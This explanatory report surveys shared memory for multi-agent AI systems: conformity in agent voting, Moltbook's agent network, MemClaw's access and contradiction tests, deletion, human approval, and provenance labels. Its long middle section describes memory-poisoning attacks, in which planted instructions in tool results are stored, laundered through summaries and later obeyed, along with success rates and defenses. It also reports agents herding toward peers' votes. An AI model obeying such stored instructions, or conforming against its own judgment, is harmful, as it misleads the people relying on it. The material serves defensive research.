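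Real models also follow earlier votes when they can see them, as the sycophants in Johnson's simulation do. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), models voted on one another's answers. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. This is better evidence for hidden voting than the simulation, although it measures herding rather than accuracy.

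Hidden votes don't remove every reason to conform. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. Each model's peers held the opposite preference to its own. Four of the six models sided with their peers more often when their own names were on the ballots. Five did so more often when they were told that the vote would affect a later evaluation. This had a strong effect on GPT-5.1, which had barely reacted to named ballots.

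In Johnson's protocol, each vote later affects the agent's reputation. Reviewers learn one another's opinions during the discussion and can guess which side will win. Hiding the votes stops them from copying a ballot, but the scoring still rewards them for predicting the majority. This incentive wouldn't influence an agent that doesn't know about the scoring, but Johnson wants agents to know the rules.

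A unanimous vote can overstate how much the agents agree. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it works, and found that agents that had adopted the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their original answers. One way to preserve disagreement is to ask each agent for a private estimate along with its public answer, as *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) does in its experiments. A store could record both.

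### Moltbook, where almost nobody objects

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and has belonged to Meta since March. It looks like Reddit, with communities, comments, upvotes and downvotes, and a reputation score called karma, but it has no review process for claims. It therefore gives some idea of how agents vote with hardly any rules to guide them.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days for *Form Without Function*. Agents left 97.3% of comments without an upvote and downvoted only 1,084 comments. Posts received 6 downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes on Reddit. A classifier found no argumentative connection to the post in 64.6% of comments, and open disagreement in 0.01%.

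Karma was almost unrelated to how active an agent was, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes carry no information about quality. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker because they compared votes with features such as a post's length and links and didn't check whether any post was true.

Other studies describe livelier communities. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards and adopt and enforce their communities' norms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) finds many of the same statistical patterns as in human forums, though upvotes grow more slowly than the size of a discussion. These findings are compatible if agents pick up a community's style without examining what its posts claim.

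It is also unclear how many of the agents acted on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect more direct human involvement from the timing of posts, assuming that agents on a schedule post at regular intervals. By this test, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts to test looked autonomous and 54.8% looked as if people were prompting them. None of the viral episodes Li traced, such as the agents' invented religion, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

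Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents acted at irregular intervals. These agents often posted or commented several times a minute, so they were almost certainly programs working in bursts.

The evidence on fake identities is clearer. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first two weeks. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), Moltbook had 2.92 million registered agents by October 2026, and 7.3% of them had a verified link to a person. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September. One averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one post every 30 minutes allows only 48.

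If AIngram's agents objected as rarely as Moltbook's, nearly every claim would become active without a vote. This comparison may be unfair to AIngram, because Moltbook's agents had no instructions to look for errors. Moltbook's agents follow a checklist that they download from the site every 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that they ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step on that list. Johnson's protocol lets agents decide which claims to review. On this evidence, an operator who wants an agent to check claims should make checking an explicit task and specify what the agent must test before letting a claim pass.

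## MemClaw, a company memory with rules on access, versions and origin

A company that owns all the agents sharing a store decides which agents exist, gives each one a key and sets the rules on what they may read and write, so it doesn't need them to vote. MemClaw is a commercial memory service for this arrangement. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw's design and reports a test of the live service. Three of the paper's five authors work for Caura.ai, the company that runs MemClaw.

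In MemClaw's terms, each customer is a tenant, and a group of its agents that work together is a fleet. Margalit and colleagues name four ways in which a memory shared by fleets can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | An agent retrieves a memory it has no right to see | A customer-support agent finds billing notes meant only for finance agents |
| Stale propagation | An update doesn't reach every agent | One agent changes a customer's shipping address, and another keeps using the old one |
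| Contradiction persistence | Conflicting memories both stay in use | An agent looks up a customer's preference and finds two that can't both hold |
| Provenance collapse | Nobody can trace a memory to its origin | An agent retrieves a fact with no writer, source system or date |

A false claim can avoid all four. For example, the 500 MB file limit would avoid them if agent A recorded it once, for the right fleet, with a date and a link to the help page.

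### What a write carries

Margalit and colleagues define a write as five pieces of information:

$$w=(a,c,s,t,p)$$

Here *a* is the agent that writes, *c* the content, *s* the scope (who may see it), *t* its place in time and *p* its provenance. For A's summary, these would be agent A, the sentence about 500 MB, A's fleet, Monday at ten o'clock and the help page.

Many memory systems return whatever is closest in meaning to the query. In this design, the software first collects memories with a similar meaning and removes those that the requesting agent may not see. It then sorts out old and new versions, attaches each memory's origin and ranks the results. The rule on access is that a memory *w* may appear in the results *r* only if the requesting agent $a_j$ is entitled to its scope under the company's policy *G*:

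$$w\in r\implies \text{auth}(a_j,s,G)$$

Each agent also has an access level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write to its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' memories, and at level 3 it can write to them. The level limits what an agent may do but doesn't indicate whether its memories are true. If an agent has its own key, the service takes the agent's identity from the key and discards any name the agent supplies, so the agent can't pose as another.

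To detect contradictions, MemClaw can store a claim as a subject, a property and a value, such as "storage service", "maximum file size" and "500 MB". If a later write gives the same subject and property a different value, MemClaw links the new memory to the old one and marks the old one as outdated. It does this only for properties that it treats as having one value at a time.

This is supersession, and in the test the newer claim always replaced the older one. That is sensible when a customer moves house. But if an engineer corrects the limit to 50 MB and another agent then rereads the help page, the agent's newer 500 MB claim would replace the correction.

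### What the live test found

The team wrote a test program, ArgusFleet, and ran it on the live service on 30 May 2026, using one newly created customer account.

To test provenance, the program wrote 50 made-up incident histories, each a chain of four memories: an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check. Every memory after the first contained the ID of the one before it. The program then fetched the last memory of each chain and followed the IDs back. It rebuilt all 50 chains, with the right writer at every step, and a typical step took 0.3 seconds. The program had to write slowly because MemClaw accepts at most ten writes a second from each customer, and in earlier runs a rejected write had cut off the rest of its chain.

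The program supplied the parent links itself, so the result proves only that MemClaw preserves the links it receives. A working agent would have to name the memories it had used, and in the shared-store experiment by Li and colleagues, the agents running on Qwen never did. An agent could also name the wrong parent, and the chain would still look complete.

To test how MemClaw handles contradictions, the program wrote two conflicting values for each of 100 facts, such as the region in which a service runs. It did this once with a short gap between the two writes and once with both writes at the same time, which made 200 pairs, or 400 writes. MemClaw accepted both writes in 90 pairs, and in all 90 the newer claim superseded the older within about six seconds. But a duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes. The filter runs before the service saves a memory and the contradiction check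 runs afterwards, so rejected writes never reach the contradiction check.

This order is a mistake, because a correction often looks like a duplicate. "The limit is 500 MB" and "The limit is 50 MB" differ by one character. If the second sentence corrects the first and the filter rejects it, the false claim stays in use and the store has no record that anyone disagreed. Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction check first when a write states a subject and property, or making the filter more lenient for such writes.

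The test probably exaggerates how often the filter blocks a correction. The published counts imply that the filter rejected both writes in 96 pairs and only one write in 14 other pairs. If it blocked only corrections, it would have accepted the first write in every pair. Margalit and colleagues concede that their test sentences were repetitive and that they can't separate the effect of this repetition from the real effect.

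They also report that no search returned two active versions of the same fact. This doesn't show that the active version is correct, because a store that has rejected a correction also has only one active version, even though that version is wrong.

In the access test, a level 1 agent read a memory from another fleet by requesting it by ID, although the rules bar level 1 agents from reading other fleets' memories. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct lookups checked only whether the memory belonged to the same customer and ignored the agent's fleet and level. The team reported the gap, and the company closed it by the next day. In a retest, level 1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's memories, while level 2 agents, which have permission, succeeded in all 36.

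Search also leaked restricted information. The program planted "secrets" for particular agents or fleets, then searched for them on behalf of others with the fleet filter on. The secret appeared in 72 of 164 searches that should have found nothing. In a separate test with ordinary facts, agents in other fleets ran 80 searches and found none of the facts. The retest covered only direct lookups, so it remains unclear how well search enforces the rules.

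MemClaw did better on stale copies. In a timing test, all eight facts appeared in the first search after the write, usually in under a second. The delay comes during the write instead. In the contradiction test, a write typically took 1.8 seconds, and about one in a hundred took 19 seconds or more.

The team tested its own product without a comparison system, so the results can't show whether MemClaw works better than another memory service or an ordinary database with access rules. The team had only one account, so it also couldn't test whether one customer can reach another's memories. It published the test program and logs, and it reports its failures in detail, including an earlier version of the contradiction test that wrongly gave a detection rate of zero.

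### Withdrawing a source

None of these tests withdrew a source, so they leave open how to decide which of the claims built on it should stay.

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, store the justifications for each belief and revise the belief when its justifications change. Johan de Kleer's version from 1986 gives each claim a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, applies such labels to knowledge that agents have written. The label of a claim *c* is

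$$L(c)=\{S_1,\dots,S_m\}$$

where each set $S_i$ contains enough evidence to support the claim by itself. If someone withdraws a set of evidence *D*, the claim survives when at least one $S_i$ has nothing in common with *D*.

Suppose the storage company admits that its help page is wrong and takes it down. Three claims in the team's store depend on that page:

| Claim | Evidence that is enough | After the page is gone |
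|---|---|---|
| The service accepts files of up to 500 MB | {help page} | Falls |
| The 300 MB monthly export needs no splitting | {help page, file listing} | Falls |
| The service accepts the 40 MB invoice archive | {help page} or {upload log} | Stays |

The first claim has no other support. The second depends on both the limit on the help page and the size in the file listing, and the size alone doesn't establish the limit. The third also followed from the help page, but the log of a successful upload supports it independently. The remaining claim is true because the real limit is 50 MB.

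A simpler system might keep one flat list of sources for each claim. It could delete every claim that lists the help page, and lose the third claim. Or it could keep every claim that still has a source left, and so keep the second, because the file listing remains. *Stashbird* (2026) takes the second approach. When a user deletes a conversation, the software removes it from each stored relation's list of sources and drops only the relations whose lists are empty. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) similarly counts references, so that deleting one memory doesn't destroy a summary that also rests on others. These methods work well if every source is sufficient alone, but they can't distinguish a claim that needs only one of its sources from a claim that needs all of them.

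Often nobody announces that a source is wrong, so the system has to detect the change itself. *TRACE* (2026), which cites Doyle's work, does this in two steps. The first proposes pairs of memories in which the later one may have invalidated the earlier, and the second checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a new destination can invalidate a restaurant tip for the old one, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary.

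### Whether models name their real sources

The reliability of a label depends on the agent that writes it. Choudhary had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers that had been retracted. For each item it created, the model had to list the sets of evidence that would be enough to support it.

Deleting only the facts that came directly from the retracted papers, as current systems do, barely helped. The share of searches that returned at least one item the model would not have produced without those papers fell only from 32.2% to 28.0%, because most of the affected items were inferences and summaries. Following the labels cut the share to 0.8%.

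To check the labels, Choudhary took away the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. When the model had decided that two names meant the same thing, its label predicted the outcome 68% of the time. For summaries the figure was 33%, based on only six summaries, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. In ten further trials with randomly withdrawn papers, labels wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries.

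The format caused much of the problem. The model had listed evidence for single sentences, but the software treated each set of evidence as sufficient for the whole summary. When the model gave every sentence its own label, the predictions were right for all the sentences with a clear outcome, and for 88% in a second test that withdrew a type of relation instead of a group of papers. The summaries also went from 181 sentences of about 16 words to 857 sentences of about seven. Short, single claims are easier to trace, though perhaps less pleasant to read.

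This method tests what the model would still conclude, but a model can fill gaps from its training, so a claim may pass even though none of the remaining papers supports it. Choudhary acknowledges this and says people would have to read the sources to check whether they support the claim.

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers doesn't replace labels, because the model builds a different graph each time. Two builds from identical abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248, so comparing builds can't show which differences the retraction caused.

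### Why deletion rarely reaches every copy

*Always-On Agents* points out that a fact a user deletes may survive in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and learned procedures. Summaries are a particular problem because they often lose the links that a deletion would have to follow. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back a change.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. After they deleted, corrected or replaced a source, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to agents. Their method withdraws everything derived from the source, rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to use only after it passes a check. It left no affected items available, but that follows from its design and holds only if the provenance is complete.

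Withdrawing everything first leaves gaps. After deletions, the method restored 22% of the items it considered for repair in one set of tasks and 5% in another. A company may well prefer a gap to an outdated entry in a medical record or a payment rule, but probably not in a list of office restaurants.

Permanent records make deletion harder still. A ledger that nobody can alter is useful to an auditor, but personal data in it can't be erased when a customer asks. Supersession keeps the old claim's text, so it doesn't erase personal data either.

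Deleting the message that states a secret may not remove it, because other messages can still reveal it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, hid 456 secrets in long conversations, each among ordinary messages that together give it away. For instance, a contract may name a firm, a filing its owner, and a dinner booking the owner's spouse. Deleting the message that stated the secret made the assistants worse at answering questions about it. But when the same model received the surviving evidence directly, it could still work out 85 to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model.

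A more thorough clean-up, in which a model chose ten more messages to delete, still left 39 to 76% of the secrets recoverable. After this clean-up, with a simple store that keeps every message unchanged, the assistant's own search led to the secret about one time in ten, but the remaining messages still revealed it more than 40% of the time. So even when an assistant can no longer answer, its memory may still contain enough to reveal the secret. Derivation links wouldn't have found these messages, because they weren't derived from the secret. However, Zhang and colleagues planted enough evidence to reveal every secret, and real conversations may contain less.

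### ContextNest, where people approve documents first

MemClaw lets agents write directly to the store, and other agents can use the new entry about a second later. ContextNest, an open specification with free software, requires a human decision between writing and use. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) opens with the kind of failure the specification should prevent: a purchasing agent approves a supplier using a risk limit that the company has already replaced, because the search index contains both versions and nobody recorded which one the agent read.

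In ContextNest, each document has a steward, a named person responsible for that document, its folder, its tag or the whole collection. The most specific assignment takes precedence, so a pricing policy can have its own steward even if someone else looks after the rest of the folder. A new version stays a draft, which agents can't use, until a reviewer other than its author publishes it. Senior reviewers can't approve their own work either.

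These rules apply only if the organisation switches on "governed" mode. By default, the software approves new documents as soon as someone creates them. A program that reads the files straight from disk can also ignore the stewards' roles, although it still sees which documents are drafts.

The software keeps every version of a document and hashes each version's content, author, date and number together with the previous version's hash. Changing an old version therefore breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. However, someone with full access could recompute all the hashes. Sulpovar and colleagues have planned tampering tests but not yet reported any. The software also records which version of each document was current at every publication and which version an agent read. With those records, an auditor could establish which risk limit the purchasing agent had used.

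In governed mode, information that an agent fetches from a live service goes into a staging area, where by default it stays for 30 days unless a steward promotes it to an approved document. The agent can use it in the same session, but other agents don't normally see it. This slows the spread of both mistakes and useful discoveries. A fleet that writes hundreds of memories a day could easily produce more than its stewards can read.

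The evidence for ContextNest is thin. To test whether it protects against outdated documents, Sulpovar and colleagues wrote old versions of six documents. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 30 questions whose answers differed between the old and new versions. Another Claude model marked the answers.

| How the model got its documents | Correct answers | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
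| ContextNest, by tag and type | 97% | 215 |
| Keyword search, old and current versions | 93% | 655 |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 90% | 725 |

The scores differ by one or two questions. Removing the old versions from the keyword search didn't improve its score, so ContextNest's small lead can't be due to approval alone. Part of the lead came from the tags, which led to the incident guide on a question about serious incidents that the keyword search failed on. An outdated document caused one clear error, when the model confidently described an abandoned format for error messages. In a smaller test without old versions, keyword search got nine of ten questions right and ContextNest eight, though ContextNest again used about a third as much input.

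The lead author works for PromptOwl, which develops the software, and the team wrote the documents and questions itself. More importantly, no stewards took part, so the tests don't measure how often human reviewers catch a false claim. Sulpovar and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a steward who approves misinformation. A steward who checked A's summary only against the help page would publish it. When the first upload failed, the company could at least look up who had approved the claim and ask what they had checked.

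## Limiting what a memory may do by where it came from

A company can admit nearly everything to its store and limit what each memory may do according to where it came from, so nobody has to vote on whether a claim is true. For example, an agent may use a claim from an unknown website to write a draft, but not to justify paying an invoice. ContextNest instead has people approve each document before it is admitted.

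Engineers developed this approach mainly to counter memory poisoning, which doesn't require the attacker to have access to the agent's memory. During ordinary work, the agent reads a web page, an email or another agent's message that contains text from an attacker, and stores part of that text as a fact or a user's preference. It may act on that entry weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

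### How often poisoning works

For an attack to succeed, the agent must store the content, retrieve it later and act on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured these steps separately. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, then gave the agent more ordinary tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five different memory systems:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Runs in which the agent obeyed at least once |
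|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

After a second model refined the wording for each system, the figures in the last column rose to between 30 and 71%. Agents obeyed less often when the memory was fuller. In a test with more varied work and about 50 ordinary conversations already in the store, they obeyed in at most 5% of later tasks, although with Memora they still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

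The agents also copied the instruction into new entries. In 18 to 40% of the cases where the instruction resurfaced in the table's runs, at least part of it came from entries the agent had written or changed since the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like established practice, much as the entries by B and C made the 500 MB limit look confirmed.

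How freely an agent writes and reads its memory strongly affects how often attacks through that memory succeed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems on the same model. OpenClaw stored malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when it chooses to, and 65% of the time in Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of every session. Averaged over the types of attack, both steps succeeded in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

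Shared stores may be more exposed than private ones. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories pushed 55 to 67% of answers towards the attacker's target, depending on the agent. Content from tools and other agents did more damage than content from users.

Some published success rates probably overstate how well these attacks would work in everyday use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack, with a claimed injection rate above 95%, was tested mostly in idealised settings. Getting a system to store the content is often easier than completing the attack. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude both stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 trials through their ordinary interfaces. In the paper's broader tests, the whole attack succeeded in 3 to 74% of trials when the later request was on a related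 subject, but in no more than 5% when it wasn't.

Filters that look for malicious text miss a lot of it. The four that Dash and colleagues tested caught between 23% and 68% of the attacks. On attacks that read like ordinary facts or past experiences, even the best caught only 43%. A filter can't easily distinguish a false sentence from a true one if they look alike, but the software can still record that the sentence came from a stranger's web page.

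### The lowest label wins

In 1977 K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed a rule for secure computer systems: information of low integrity must not influence anything that requires high integrity. Integrity here means trustworthiness. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, and anything made from several pieces gets the lowest label among them:

$$I(y)=\min\{I(x_1),\dots,I(x_n)\}$$

Here *y* is the new item and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the items it depends on. Every action has a minimum level, and the software refuses the action if any input falls below that level. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. It can also protect secrets, using a second set of labels that restrict who may receive the data.

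Suppose a company's policy requires staff to pay approved suppliers within 30 days, and an unknown web page gives an account number for a supplier called Acme. An agent combines the two in a note: "Pay Acme within 30 days, to this account."

| Item | Label | May inform a draft? | May authorise a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | High | Yes | Yes |
| Web page | Low | Yes | No |
| Note made from both | Low | Yes | No |

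The agent can use the note to draft an email asking Acme to confirm the account, but not to make a payment. The 30-day rule in the note is low-trust too, although it came from the policy. The policy keeps its high-trust label, so the agent can go back to it for the rule. Two separate notes would have avoided the problem, which is another reason to store one short claim per note.

Several agent systems now restrict how data may be used according to its origin. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a program before any outside text arrives. A second model, which can't change the program, reads the outside text and extracts values from it. Each value keeps a record of its origin, so a payment tool can require that the account number come from a trusted source. *APPA* (2026) gives combined data the lowest trust level among its inputs,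 as in Biba's model, and can handle unlabelled tools.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fides, a Microsoft system that replaces low-trust text with a placeholder. The planning model can pass "email 3" to another tool without reading the email, so its own decisions stay high-trust. On a standard set of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against one using Fides. However, Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the test's attacks used, which a real company wouldn't know in advance.

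The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed. Running on GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed 70 to 99% of tasks, depending on the type of work, and Fides completed 41 to 59%. A simpler agent with labels but no placeholders completed only 20% of the chat tasks, compared with 93% without the checks.

SPA, which Girrens and Wang built, keeps the labels when it stores a result. If an agent saves an invoice from an outsider on Monday, the account number is still low-trust when the user asks on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA also applies the label to decisions based on the invoice. If the agent pays because the invoice says it is overdue, SPA treats the payment as dependent on the invoice, even if the amount and the account number come from elsewhere.

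In SPA's main test, fixing the plan in advance stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Adding labels stopped those four, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. The labels may help more than this suggests, since Girrens and Wang say that the attack they used hardly tests delayed poisoning.

### Authority bound to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies the same idea to long-term memory and tries to prove that it works. A program outside the language model, called the monitor, records each memory's origin at the moment of writing. It goes by the channel through which the content arrived and ignores what the content says about itself. The origin fixes the memory's authority:

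| Origin | Authority |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | May lead to an action |
| The agent's own notes | May inform |
| Anything else | None |

A note that an agent writes from a web page gets the same level of authority as the page, however the agent words it. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, its output gets the input's level. Memories without authority can still appear in answers, with their origin shown, but they can't determine a payee, a setting or the recipient of a file.

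Louck calls this authority "non-malleable", which means that an attacker can't reshape a memory into one with more authority. If $D(x)$ is the authority that a defence gives to memory *x*, then

$$D(\tau(x))\sqsubseteq D(x)$$

where the symbol in the middle means "no higher than", and $\tau$ is any combination of three changes: the agent summarises the content, a trusted tool repeats it, or several untrusted items agree with it. Louck calls such changes laundering, because they can hide where a claim came from. Derivation links alone don't prevent this if a summary can drop them, as it could in MemClaw, where the writer supplies the links.

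A memory's authority can rise if at least two independent trusted sources support its value, or if the user approves the exact action. For example, when an email gives a new account number for Acme, the agent may pay that account if the company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service both give that number. Otherwise, the monitor asks the user. The user's approval covers one payment of one amount to one account, and it lapses if any of these changes.

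Louck checked the rules with TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can explore every situation they allow. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. In all 3,270 situations the model could reach, no untrusted memory led to a consequential action unless its authority had risen in one of those two ways. The program found violations when the decision instead depended on content or on links that a summary can erase, and when the monitor didn't record a memory's origin at the moment of writing.

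A further check found that no single step from any permitted situation breaks the property. Louck argues by hand that this extends the result to any number of memories and sessions, but no program has verified that argument.

This approach depends on correct labels. The proof assumes that the monitor can authenticate each channel, that the attacker can't forge an origin or approve actions as the user, and that the trusted sources are independent. It doesn't cover memory that several agents share, such as the store that A, B and C use.

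In the main experiment, Louck compared five approaches on eight models from six companies:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after laundering | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions allowed automatically, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
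| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The third and fourth rows are Louck's own versions of other people's systems. The fourth represents CaMeL and Fides but assumes that everything in memory is clean, so it could hardly have stopped an attack through memory. Its result is weak evidence of how well either system does what it was designed to do.

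Other tests gave the same zeros as the last row. Louck's method stopped all 1,152 trials of four attacks that other researchers had published, which succeeded 38% of the time against an unprotected agent. It also stopped every attack when the agent used Mem0, which rewrites content as it stores it. But the monitor knew the true origins in these tests, so they don't measure how often a company would label origins incorrectly.

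The monitor takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a language model that judges the content. The 1.3-microsecond figure excludes the work of setting up trusted channels and the time users spend on approvals.

Louck reports no loss of usefulness, which seems to contradict SPA's drop from 53% to 29%, but the two studies used different tasks and treat refusals differently. SPA rejects a plan that would use low-trust data in a high-trust action, while Louck's monitor looks for trusted support and then asks the user. When Louck removed the option of trusted support, the share of useful tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The last column of the table shows that the monitor also stopped every legitimate action without trusted support until a user confirmed it. Louck doesn't know how often routine work has two independent trusted sources, which will largely determine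 how annoying the system is.

### Scoring trust instead

SuperLocalMemory, a design by V. P. Bhardwaj, gives each memory a trust score based on its content when an agent writes it. Louck's version allows an action if at least one memory behind it looks harmless or at least two memories agree. Under that rule, A's 500 MB limit would have passed as soon as B repeated it. Louck's version stopped every direct attack but made no difference to laundered ones, 68% of which succeeded with or without it.

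A competitor's version may be weaker than the original, so Louck also had a language model rate each memory from 0 to 100 for malice and tried different cut-offs. The strictest cut-off blocked every attack and every legitimate action. A moderate one let through 19% of the attacks and 85% of the legitimate actions. At the first cut-off that allowed all the legitimate actions, 26% of the attacks succeeded. These figures come from only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions on three models, but they fit what Dash and colleagues found about filters.

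Scoring the writer has a similar weakness. If agent A has an excellent record, its summary of a bad page gets A's good score, while an origin label would give it the page's low score. Scores have one advantage over labels. A sensible judge might question an implausible figure from a reliable supplier, but a system that checks only the origin would accept it.

### Who may raise a label

Low-trust labels spread quickly. Suppose one source in ten is low-trust and an agent writes each note from five sources picked at random. About 59% of the notes will be high-trust, because $0.9^5\approx 0.59$. If another agent then writes summaries from five such notes each, with no sources in common, only about 7% of the summaries will be high-trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point "label explosion", where every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish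 anything. In SPA's test, the label check stopped about 53% of all runs.

Finer labels slow this down, but a company that wants to use outside information for anything important will eventually have to raise a label. Fides can do this by having a separate model read an untrusted email, for example, and return only yes or no. The company may decide to trust that answer because one word can't carry hidden instructions. This works well for "Does this email ask for a meeting?" but would be a bad idea for "Has Acme confirmed its new account?", because a false yes would be enough for a fraud to succeed.

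Users can raise a label by approving an action. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which people click yes without reading, and that attackers can talk users into approving. A company could ask for fewer confirmations by trusting more sources, but each added source gives attackers another way in.

Two trusted sources are safer than one only if they don't depend on each other. Louck tested this by letting an attacker control some of them:

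| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two independent ones | Two | 67% |
| Two independent ones | Three | 0% |
| Two with a common owner or supplier, counted separately | Two | 67% |
| Two with a common owner or supplier, counted as one | Two | 0% |

Someone has to specify which sources the monitor should group together. If a clerk updated Acme's entry in the supplier register after reading the fraudulent email, the register and the email would agree for the same reason that A's and B's entries did, but the monitor would count the register as a trusted source. The bank's confirmation service might still detect the fraud if it checks who owns the account.

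A trusted source can also make an honest mistake. Most companies would put their storage service's help page on the trusted list, so the page's incorrect 500 MB limit would get a high label, while an engineer's public forum post giving the correct limit of 50 MB would get a low one. An agent following the rules would schedule the transfer of 300 MB files and disregard the only accurate warning.

Labels do even less to protect the answers that agents give people. Louck found that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defence, including the new one, which controls only consequential actions. Sending C's instructions to customers might not count as consequential, so even a file limit with a low-trust label could reach them. Somebody has to decide which actions are consequential, which tools to trust and which sources may raise a label, and an administrator usually does this before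 any claim arrives. One bad entry on the trusted list can therefore affect thousands of claims that nobody will look at individually.

If several companies share a store, they also have to agree on whose list applies. One company's trusted tool is an outside source to another, and a supplier would benefit from giving its own documentation a high label. Louck suggests a federation of authorities that would recognise one another's labels, but leaves its design to future work. The members would have to decide who may join and what to do when a member vouches for something false.

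## Signed records of origin, for content and for agents

A company can label its own memories by origin, but outsiders have little reason to believe the labels. Digital signatures let outsiders check who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Camera makers and AI companies already sign records for pictures and video, and some researchers want AI agents to sign what they write too.

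### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Hashes, the short codes that seal votes in Johnson's protocol, also work for files of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a feature film. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But anyone who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it, so a hash alone doesn't show who made the file.

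A signature adds a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. If $H(m)$ is the hash of a message *m*, then

$$\sigma=\text{Sign}(\text{private key},H(m)),\qquad \text{Verify}(\text{public key},H(m),\sigma)=\text{valid or invalid}$$

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature $\sigma$ that passes, but anyone can run the check. Suppose the storage service signs a help page that gives its file limit as 50 MB. If an attacker changes the figure to 500 MB, the hash changes and the check fails. If the service's own writer types 500 by mistake and the service signs the page, the check still succeeds.

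The reader also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company or product. The authority's own certificate may come from a higher authority, and the chain has to end at one that the reader's software already trusts. Web browsers check websites the same way.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

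Content Credentials is the main standard for signing records about media. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing it in 2021. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now publishes it and reports having over 300 members (C2PA, 2025).

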